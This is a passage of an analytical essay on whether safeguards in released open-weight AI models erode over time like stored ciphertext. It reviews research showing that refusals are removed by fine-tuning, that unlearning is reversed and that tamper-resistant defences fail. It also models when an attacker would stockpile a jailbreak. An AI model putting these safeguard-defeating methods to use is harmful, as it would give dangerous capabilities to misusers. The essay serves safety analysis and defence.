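The most common reason to keep a copy is to use the model. People's Daily mentions businesses that run models on their own servers to keep their data private, and others that adapt a free model because training one from scratch would cost too much. The display manufacturer BOE, for instance, used Chinese open weights to build a model for its factories, and developers in Singapore based a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment need the exact model the original team used, so they have to keep old versions even when better ones exist.

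Some people have reason to keep a copy in case the hosting ends. Anyone whose software relied on Runway's page learned this in 2024, and threatened restrictions from two governments made keeping a copy a sensible precaution in 2026. Nobody appears to have measured how common this is, and an outside observer can't distinguish a copy kept as a precaution from one that somebody forgot to delete.

Other people keep copies because they want a model without safeguards now. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk given in late 2025, Casper estimated that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models deliberately stripped of safeguards. He also cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who generate child sexual abuse images prefer open models because they can run them offline, with little chance of moderation or detection. These offenders use their private copies to commit the crime,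 and don't need to wait for a better method of attack.

Defeating the safeguards later is the motive for keeping weights that would match store now, decrypt later, and it is the only one without a documented example. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short list of motives for stealing unreleased weights, includes removing the safeguards, selling the model to another state and getting early access to it, but not holding the weights until someone invents a better attack. This omission is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, since Banerjee describes the list as hastily written and it covers theft, not downloads. A stronger reason to doubt that many people do this is that refusal training can be removed in minutes, so an attacker has little reason to wait unless the developer filtered the model's training data.

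There is no documented case of an intelligence agency keeping such a collection, but that is weak evidence that none does, because a download made for long-term storage looks like any other. Storing a very large model costs $19 a year, so an agency with any interest in the subject might well collect all released weights in case they become useful.

Whether anyone is keeping copies now matters much less for released weights than for ciphertext. If nobody records this year's encrypted conversations, nobody can decrypt them in 2040, however good quantum computers are by then. Eavesdroppers have to record before they know whether the effort will be worthwhile, which is why defenders care so much about who is recording now. But someone who becomes interested in attacking Kimi K3 in 2040 can probably just download it then. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore gains little from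 establishing that nobody is currently hoarding weights, and has to assume that the file will be available to whoever wants it later.

Intent would matter more if public copies became scarce. If governments forced the main sites to drop a model and most users moved on to newer ones, a group that had kept the weights would have something latecomers would struggle to find. Nothing like this has happened to a leading model so far.

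### Closed weights behind encryption

"Store now, decrypt later" could apply literally if an eavesdropper recorded closed weights as they travelled, encrypted, between data centres. If the two ends had agreed on a key with a method that quantum computers can break, a future machine could recover the key and decrypt the whole model, and Mosca's inequality would apply without adjustment. The recording would be unusually attractive to an attacker, who might find everything of value in one session and so need to use scarce quantum computing time on only a few keys. A developer could prevent this by using post-quantum key agreement, or by sharing a long symmetric key in advance through another channel.

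No public report describes such an interception. The weights would also become outdated while the attacker waited for a quantum computer that could decrypt them. Banerjee doubts that stolen frontier weights are worth much money if open models are only a couple of months behind. That argument is much stronger if the thief has to wait years to read the weights.

### Attackers who hold back a method

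People do have a reason to save attacks, as distinct from models. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone who finds a strong jailbreak for a hosted model may do better to keep it for a more capable successor. If they use it now, the company may notice and block it, though someone else may find and report the same jailbreak while they wait.

The essay turns this into a small calculation. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let *d* be the number of months that AI capability takes to double. The attacker gets 1 unit of value from using the jailbreak today, and each doubling adds another unit. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then

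*U*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*d*).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it is worth if it does. The expected value is highest at

*t* = *h*/ln 2 − *d*,

or about 1.44*h* − *d*, unless that is negative, in which case the attacker should act at once. The essay takes *d* to be about 4.3 months. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year is then best kept for 13 months. It has a 47% chance of surviving that long, but would be worth four times as much, so waiting almost doubles the expected value. If the half-life is under three months, waiting doesn't pay.

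The result depends heavily on the assumption that value grows by a fixed amount with each doubling, which the essay acknowledges could be wrong in either direction. The calculation also treats the choice as all or nothing, when an attacker might use a jailbreak sparingly. The essay considers it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as some groups do with software flaws, but gives no example. Its more modest claim, that better attacks may exist than the ones people have revealed, is sound.

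A developer can't patch weights on an attacker's own disk, so a method that works on them will keep working. The attacker can also use the method without revealing it. But the saved model doesn't improve when newer ones are released, so waiting adds nothing to its value unless someone finds a way to get more out of the old weights. An attacker who can already defeat the safeguards therefore has more reason to do so now than to wait.

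The same attacker still has a reason to keep the method secret. If it became public, developers could test their next models against it and perhaps train them to resist it. A secret method might work on several generations of open models, so it would be more useful to keep than a collection of old weights, which anyone can download.

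## How later methods defeat refusals and knowledge removal

Keeping old weights for a future attack makes sense only if later methods can do something that today's can't. Anyone can already remove the refusals from an open model. Existing methods also recover most of the knowledge that unlearning hides, though filtering the training data has resisted attack longest.

### Refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that copies with refusals removed appear within days of nearly every popular open-weight release. People make them with a public method that edits the weights directly, needs no specially prepared data and takes minutes on consumer hardware.

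In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion weights, to find out how widespread the weakness is. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched through 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can produce a model that agrees to everything but is useless. When the team ignored the limit, one model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

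An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with high marks for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on each, including five versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened. In a smaller trial, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, so a larger model seems no safer. Two of the nine attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. They also raised the scores, so people can weaken a model's refusals without intending to.

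A developer that relies on refusal training alone should assume that the safeguard will last for days.

### What unlearning leaves in the file

Further training can reverse most of the effect of unlearning, which otherwise looks more durable than refusals. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues measured this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* using WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions, and 31.2% after a well-known unlearning method called RMU. The team then fine-tuned the unlearned model in 26 different ways, and its average score rose to 64.9%, recovering 86% of the loss.

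That result alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, since training on biology can also teach biology. O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They applied circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, and then trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The safeguard quickly stopped working, although the articles were not about the hazardous biology. Models with filtered training data were given the same further training, and their scores on the hazardous subject didn't change.

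Unlearned knowledge is therefore the part of a model most like ciphertext. But an eavesdropper who stores encrypted messages has to wait for a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt them, while ordinary fine-tuning could already restore unlearned knowledge when these unlearning methods came out. An attacker would have a reason to wait only if a developer found an unlearning method that withstood the fine-tuning available at the time.

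### Defences built to withstand tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues designed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, makes a temporary copy and attacks it with 64 steps of hostile fine-tuning. (In one step, or update, the computer adjusts the weights once after reading a small batch of examples.) The developer then changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process, 750 times in the main experiments. If θ stands for the weights, the training looks for the θ that minimises

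*λ*₁ × average of *L*_tamper(attack(θ)) + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(θ).

The first term is small if the model still lacks the hazardous ability after the simulated attacks, and the second is small if its ordinary abilities are intact. The two *λ*s set the balance between them.

TAR's initial results were impressive. The model scored 28.1% on the biosecurity questions, and its average score rose only to 35.2% after the 26 attacks that had undone RMU. But TAR also lowered scores on questions the model was supposed to keep answering well, by an average of 10.6 percentage points over three hazardous subjects. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training and 84.8% against one with circuit breaking.

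Tamirisa and colleagues assumed a compute-bounded attacker who might run 500 steps of fine-tuning but wouldn't use a significant fraction of the computing that the original training took. They reasoned that anyone with that much computing could train their own model without safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit, but 500 steps fall far below it, so the tests covered only the bottom of the range. O'Brien and colleagues remark that an attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run many more.

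TAR's designers also reported that it gave uneven protection against fine-tuning that needs less computation and against some step sizes not used in its training. In December 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on TAR and on an earlier defence, RepNoise, with changes such as a different random seed, training program or data set. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that those changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but that it scored only about 18% on their general exam, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and made no difference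 on the other two.

SEAM, a later defence, tries to make a model lose general ability as fine-tuning improves it at harmful tasks. In May 2026, Kuo, Yadav and Smith tested SEAM and TAR and found that simple attacks defeated both (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Russinovich notes that these attacks left the models' abilities intact, avoiding the loss that SEAM is designed to cause.

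The same month, Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen defences, some meant to stop harmful training from making progress and others to ruin the model if it does. They argued that both kinds are flawed because developers design them for a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a few steps or makes small changes to the weights. The developer has to commit to a defence before release, and the attacker can then train for longer.

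To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples. Each run went through the examples three times, for 3,375 steps, and they repeated it at three step sizes. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the smallest was only 0.022. The defences failed most clearly on Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

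One defence, VAA, kept the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr was much less capable, scoring 42.5% on a set of general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. Each of the 72 conditions had only one run, with one set of harmful examples, so the exact figures could change. The experiment also can't show whether VAA would have kept working under a longer attack.

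These defences have some effect against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defence from 2024, then cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect someone who unknowingly fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful examples. Against a full-strength attack, every version of both defences still left a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last several hundred.

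### Knowledge that was never there

*TamperBench* didn't test data filtering. The main evidence on filtering is still an August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues. Its models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models showed substantial resistance throughout the attack, which took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips.

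O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that an attacker could easily run a few thousand more. They expect finding good material to be the hard part. Their attack used documents from the WMDP project, whose data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Those documents are a fairly harmless stand-in, and documents on a dangerous subject might be much harder to collect. Nobody has measured how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

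The team tested how well filtered models use material in the prompt by writing 1,000 questions, each answered in the abstract of a biology paper, and supplying the abstract with the question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Even so, the model may add little for an attacker, since someone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it.

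Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. Their own evidence comes from fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions, which a model can partly answer without the knowledge being tested. On the original quiz, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could guess from the choices alone.

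In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked two of these models again. A model's weights can often be rewritten so that it gives identical answers but responds differently to training. The team rewrote the filtered model's weights to make it learn faster, which takes one pass over part of the weight file and no data. After 293 fine-tuning updates, it reached 69.3% accuracy on the training material, compared with 58.5% for the filtered model with its original weights and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. The opposite rewrite made the unfiltered model slower to train than the filtered one.

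Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance measured in 2025 was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. That goes somewhat further than their evidence. On material outside the training set, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, so the rewriting closed only about three-fifths of the original gap. They also ran each attack only three times, and for far fewer steps than the 2025 study. Their results show that a simple rewriting of the weights can remove much of filtering's apparent advantage in speed, but not that the filtered weights already contained hazardous biology, which their attack still had to teach the model.

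This is the closest published case to "store now, decrypt later" for a model's safeguards. Anyone who downloaded the filtered model in August 2025 and kept it could attack it more effectively in late 2026, using a method the model's developers hadn't tested. They probably didn't need to wait, though, because researchers had described this general kind of equivalent rewriting by 2017.

### How long the defences lasted

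The table gives the month each defence appeared and the earliest failure reported in the studies above. Someone may have broken a defence sooner, so the intervals are upper limits.

| Defence | Published | Shown to fail | By | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | March 2024 | August 2024 | Tamirisa and colleagues | 5 months |
| Circuit breaking | June 2024 | August 2024 | Tamirisa and colleagues | 2 months |
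| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | Qi and colleagues | 4 months |
| Booster | September 2024 | February 2026 | Hossain and colleagues | 17 months |
| SEAM | 2025 | May 2026 | Kuo and colleagues | 5 to 16 months |
| Data filtering | August 2025 | October 2026 (in part) | Rosati and colleagues | 14 months |

These intervals measure the time until each defence was tested, not how long it could have withstood attack. Most of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning that anyone could have run on the day the defence came out. RMU was already weak when it was released in March 2024, five months before this test, and the same attack would have succeeded in the first week.

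The sample is also too small and too selective to give a failure rate. Researchers choose to attack defences that have attracted attention, and successful attacks are easier to publish than unsuccessful ones. The table leaves out defences that have survived or that nobody has retested. Every entry dates from March 2024 or later, so it is too early to tell whether any defence would have lasted five years. "Failure" also covers different results, from RMU's near-total collapse to the narrower gap for filtering.

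The median interval is therefore not a meaningful value for *z*, the time until the protection breaks, in Mosca's inequality. The record does justify distrust of a new defence that only its designers have tested, and it gives developers no basis for promising that any of these methods will protect released weights for years.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

A mathematical guarantee would be better than a record of survived attacks. Rosati and colleagues define one in terms of the number of training updates an attacker needs. Let θ be the released weights and *A* a fully specified attack, including its data, its step size and the weights it changes. Let θ_*t* be the weights after *t* updates, and let *L* measure how badly the model performs the harmful task, averaged over any randomness in the attack. The number of updates to success is

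*τ*(θ; *A*) = the smallest *t* for which *L*(θ_*t*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the level at which the attack counts as successful. If the attack never gets there, *τ* is infinite. A guarantee is then a number *B* such that

*B* ≤ *τ*(θ; *A*) for every attack *A* in a stated family.

*B* cannot exceed the number of updates that the fastest attack in the family needs. An attack outside the family may need far fewer updates without contradicting the guarantee, which covers only attacks in the family.

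A model with a single weight *a* shows how a guarantee about the number of updates an attacker needs can depend on the step size. The model multiplies its input, which is always 1 or −1, by *a*. The harmful task is to return the input unchanged, so the attacker wants *a* = 1. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0. The loss on this task is *L* = ½(*a* − 1)², and the step size is the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that *a* moves in each update. Suppose the attacker succeeds when the loss is 0.01 or less. A guarantee of 19 updates is correct for an attack with a step size of 0.1, but an attacker who uses a step size of 1 needs only one update.

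The released model in this example outputs 0 for every input, so it contains no information about the harmful task. Researchers measure this with mutual information, which is zero here because knowing the model's output doesn't help anyone predict the right answer. Even so, recovery takes only one update. A guarantee based on mutual information alone has to hold for every model with the same value, including this one, so when mutual information is zero, it can't ensure that recovery takes more than one update.

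Rosati and colleagues give another example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. If the developer releases it with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, ordinary training restores the task in one update. If both weights are 0, the same training never makes any progress, because changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0. Yet the two releases behave identically and contain the same information about the task. The team saw a less extreme version of this effect in a small language model after unlearning. Rewriting its weights in an equivalent form cut the number of updates needed for recovery from 280 to 25, though that was a single comparison.

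These examples are much simpler than a model that has to learn virology. They rule out a general proof, but filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker in practice, as Rosati and colleagues say. A guarantee would also have to limit how fast any permitted attack can progress, from the first update to the last.

Cryptographers usually define security as a game instead of listing attacks one by one. They try to show that no attacker with a limited amount of computation can win the game without solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines security this way for schemes in which a developer publishes a disguised version of a model's weights. The disguised model must give the same answers as the original, within a small tolerance, while keeping the original weights secret.

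In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives the disguised weights and wins by reconstructing the originals closely enough. In the efficient-inference game, the attacker wins by getting the right answers with less computation than the disguised version needs. In the indistinguishability game, the attacker receives two sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and one disguised set, and wins by identifying which original was disguised. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, the attacker's advantage is 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. A scheme passes a game if every attacker within the computing limit has a negligible advantage.

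The weight-recovery game is the weakest of the three tests, because anyone who can recover the original weights with little computation can also run them at full speed and compare them with the two candidates. A scheme that passes either of the other games must therefore pass this one. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that can slow unauthorised use by a factor of up to eight, fails even this test, since Yang and colleagues extracted the original weights from the disguised ones. Its designers had relied on an informal belief that the disguise was hard to reverse.

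All three games test whether a scheme protects the developer's property. A scheme could pass them all and still do nothing to prevent misuse, because the disguised model answers harmful requests just as the original would. A game for safeguards would let the attacker change the weights, and the attacker would win if the model then helped with harmful requests and kept its general ability. *TamperBench* scores models in much this way, but it uses nine attacks, while a game would cover every attacker within a computing limit. None of the defences in the table has been proven to resist every such attacker.

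### Answers that an attacker can't check

Russinovich, writing in August 2026, accepts that attackers will remove the refusals and tries to make the answers they then get unreliable. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates removing the refusals and teaches the model, in that altered state, to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical detail wrong. Other parts of the training keep the unaltered model refusing. A preliminary experiment with a harmless marker phrase showed that an attack can trigger a behaviour taught this way. The model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before the attack and in 99.98% afterwards.

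O'Brien and colleagues had already tried the simpler approach of adding rewritten, incorrect biology documents to a filtered model's training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the hazardous subject. Russinovich's approach instead trains the model to give false answers specifically in the state that an attacker creates.

The method met its preset criteria on seven of eight models. After an attack, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. Another AI model judged the answers. A human expert checked a sample, and adjusting for the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it remained positive on the models the expert audited.

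The defence depends on the attacker being unable to tell good answers from bad. An attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the details on which the answers agree. With 64 answers per question, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test questions on one model and 62.5% on another. On the first model, an attacker who could check every detail would have succeeded on 41.7%. Checking alone couldn't recover the correct details that never appeared in any of the 64 answers.

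Outside information weakens the defence more. Russinovich fine-tuned an attacked model on 100 answers from a different open model, without checking whether they were right, and the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 30%. The same training on deliberately false answers brought no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the answers. The defence also works only if the developer has never published an ordinary version of the model, because an attacker could use that instead. A jailbreak prompt gets around the defence too, because it doesn't change the weights and only changed weights trigger the false answers.

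Planting errors is itself risky, because a procedure that fails isn't necessarily safe. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Someone who innocently downloads an altered copy could also get false answers that sound confident. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says safe use would need stronger checks on the false answers.

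Of all these defences, making the model give false answers gives an attacker the clearest reason to keep it and wait. The false answers stay the same, while more textbooks, papers and later AI systems appear that could expose them. But an attacker who has a source good enough to correct the old model's answers may no longer need the old model.

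## What falling compute costs do to a fixed safeguard

A developer can't strengthen a safeguard in weights it has already released, but the cost of undoing it changes every year. That cost falls when chips do more work per dollar, when researchers learn to train models with less computation, and when someone finds a better attack. Cheaper chips and better training methods also make it cheaper to train a new model with no safeguard, so only a better attack gives the old weights an advantage over starting again.

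### The price of chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles the amount every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An earlier estimate from the same group, in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024), was lower than 49%.

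Those figures use purchase prices and end in 2025. An attacker who needs a few chips for a few days would rent them, and rents rose in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly rent of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, apparently because companies couldn't get enough of the newer chips. By late November the H100's rent had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026), a newspaper report that mentions tight credit as a possible cause. The spot rent of the newer B200 rose 28% between May and November, and the price of a two-year contract rose 14% (钛媒体, *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*).

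A shortage of memory chips is also raising the price of new machines. According to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), manufacturers told large customers that many Nvidia servers shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more because of memory prices. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. At least for someone renting H100s, undoing a safeguard released in late 2025 cost more a year later, unless attacks had improved.

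### Training with less computation

Researchers measure training efficiency by how much computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the amount falls about sixfold a year. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. Then they looked at three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to find out how much ability extra computation buys. On average, a model gained 0.168 points for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of its training computation. Leading models were meanwhile improving by 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computation explained. Matching that yearly improvement with computation alone would take

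*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much of it.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families differ on how much extra computation helps. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, after allowing for training that follows the main run. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates 16 to 60 by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least computation. That comes closer to measuring what a latecomer would save by copying an existing ability, but the estimate can be too high if the first model to reach a level was unusually inefficient.

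Savings from hardware and from training methods multiply. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold by 2019. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, hardware would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Together, those gains would make matching the classifier almost 500 times cheaper.

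### How long an attacker has to wait

Suppose that undoing a safeguard costs *C* on the day of release, that an attacker can spend *B*, and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives the wait until the attacker can afford the job:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

If a safeguard costs $10 million to undo and an attacker has $10,000, the cost must fall a thousandfold before the attacker can afford it. If only hardware improves, at *g* = 1.4, this takes about 20 years. If training efficiency also improves sixfold a year and the attacker gets the full benefit, *g* is 1.4 × 6 = 8.4 and the wait is about 3 years. The dollar amounts are illustrative, and so is 1.4, a round number between the two hardware estimates.

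| Assumed yearly improvement | *g* | Years until the attacker can afford it | Extra years if the safeguard costs ten times as much to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, at Rahman's rate | 1.3 | 26.3 | 8.8 |
| Hardware, illustrative | 1.4 | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| Hardware, at Epoch AI's newer rate | 1.49 | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| Hardware and sixfold training efficiency | 8.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Hardware and fiftyfold training efficiency | 70 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

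Because the formula uses a logarithm, each tenfold increase in the cost of undoing a safeguard delays the attacker by the same amount for a given *g*. The delay is nearly seven years at *g* = 1.4 but only 13 months at *g* = 8.4. A tenfold gap is also common between the attack a defence was tested against and the one it will face. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from other security researchers that few realistic attackers can afford to run 100 rounds of an attack but not 1,000.

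A temporary rise in prices delays an attacker longer when progress is slow. If rents go up 60% in one year and then fall at the old rate, the attacker in the 20-year example has to wait about 2.4 years longer. The attacker in the 3-year example has to wait less than five months longer, since training efficiency keeps improving while chips are expensive.

For refusal training the formula gives a negative number, because an attacker can afford to remove it on release day. The calculation is useful only for a safeguard that is expensive to undo at release. No defence tested so far has been shown to cost close to $10 million to undo.

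The formula also leaves out an attacker's costs other than computation. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would cost only about $112 at September's H100 rental price, but the biology text it used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. An attacker with $10,000 who had to assemble such a collection from scratch could never afford to, however cheap chips became. Once somebody else published the collection, however, obtaining the text would cost almost nothing.

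### Do the savings carry over to tampering?

The 3-year figure assumes that tampering with an old model gets cheaper as fast as training a new one does. This probably overstates how fast the attacker's costs fall, because many of the savings in training come from new model designs, and an attacker with old weights is stuck with the old design.

The savings from better algorithms also seem to be much smaller in small training runs, and most tampering is done in small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had attributed to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Even with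 estimates for innovations they didn't test, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scale.

Most of the rest came from changes that help more as the training run grows. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way from small experiments to the size of real models, so their breakdown of the total is tentative. But the small experiments, which are the most relevant to tampering, showed modest gains.

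Better training data may be more useful to an attacker. The Epoch AI newsletter post suggests that most recent progress comes from data, including text written by other models. It gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the computation used to train BERT. An attacker could likewise fine-tune an old model on a newer one's answers. This works only if the newer model will provide the missing knowledge, in which case the attacker may as well use the newer model.

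For tampering with an existing file, *g* is therefore probably closer to the hardware rate than to 8.4. Better attacks lower the cost further, and tend to do so suddenly. In one comparison, for example, Rosati and colleagues' rewriting of a small model's weights made unlearned knowledge about 11 times quicker to restore. At *g* = 1.4, a cost drop of that size brings the attacker's date forward by about seven years. Nobody has a reliable rate for such discoveries, so a forecast based on compute prices alone could greatly overestimate a safeguard's lifetime.

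### The cost of training a replacement

No sensible attacker would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equally capable model without one. Tamirisa and colleagues relied on this limit when they set their attacker's budget. If undoing the safeguard costs *C* and training the replacement costs *R*, the attacker pays whichever is lower, so raising *C* above *R* adds no protection.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of undoing the safeguard and the cost of training a replacement in the same proportion. Suppose these are $10 million and $100 million at release. After ten years at *g* = 1.4, they are about $346,000 and $3.5 million. Many more people can then afford to undo the safeguard, but it still costs a tenth as much as retraining. If undoing it had been more expensive than retraining at release, it would stay more expensive as long as both costs fell at the same rate, unless someone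 found a better attack.

If training a new model gets cheaper faster than tampering with an old one, the old file eventually stops being the cheaper option. With the same starting prices, if retraining becomes 8.4 times cheaper each year and tampering gets cheaper only through better hardware, the two costs are equal after about 15 months, at roughly $6.5 million. After 4.3 years, a replacement costs $10,000 to train, while undoing the safeguard still costs $2.3 million. An attacker with $10,000 could train a replacement at that point, rather than wait until year 20 to afford undoing the safeguard. An elevenfold improvement in attacks when the costs met would make the old file cheaper again, but only for about 16 months.

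The 4.3-year estimate is probably too short, because it relies on training efficiency improving sixfold a year until a run costs $10,000. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the gains shrink well before costs fall that far. Training a model from scratch also takes more skill than fine-tuning one, and the $100 million covers only computation. Near the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, with no yearly gain in efficiency, using the old file would remain cheaper than training a new model.

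According to the newsletter post, if software progress is rapid and easy to copy, novices could afford to train a model capable of helping them make a biological weapon shortly after the first such model appears. No safeguard on the first model would prevent that. An attacker may not even have to train such a model, since somebody else may release one for free.

### Why a longer key works better

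Encryption also has to withstand falling computing costs, but its designers can add a huge margin of safety with little extra computation. Someone without the key to a good symmetric cipher has to try the possible keys. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, one extra bit offsets 1.7 years of progress, and twelve bits offset 20 years. Going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key would offset more than two centuries of progress and make the program only slightly slower.

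The sender of a message has to choose the key length in advance, just as a developer has to choose a safeguard before release. But a little extra effort by the sender creates an enormous amount of work for the attacker, and no known safeguard for model weights does this. The training method TAR is closer to the reverse, since it used 48,000 simulated attack steps in total to protect a model against attackers who might run 500.

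A longer key provides the expected margin only if attackers can do no better than guess. Shor's algorithm, for example, does far better than guessing against public-key systems. For both encryption and open-weight models, a better method of attack can eliminate a margin that would have lasted decades against cheaper hardware. Cryptographers can state how much work the best known attack requires and choose a key length to match, but developers of open-weight models have no comparable setting to adjust.

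However hard a safeguard on released weights is to undo, an attacker can avoid it by training a replacement model. If a replacement costs $100 million at release and the price falls by a factor of 8.4 each year, no safeguard could keep the capability from an attacker with $10,000 for more than 4.3 years. A longer encryption key has no such limit, because an eavesdropper can't learn what a private message says by writing a new one.

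## How long an old model stays worth attacking

Developers keep publishing better open models, so an attacker can often download a replacement for an old model instead of training one. Nothing can replace a stored message if the secret in it exists nowhere else. This difference is the most serious objection to comparing released weights with stored ciphertext, and its strength depends on what attackers can get instead of the old model.

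Let *c* be how well an archived model does the attacker's task once its safeguards are gone, and *s* how well the best substitute does it. To the attacker, the archived copy is worth

*V* = *c* − *s*,

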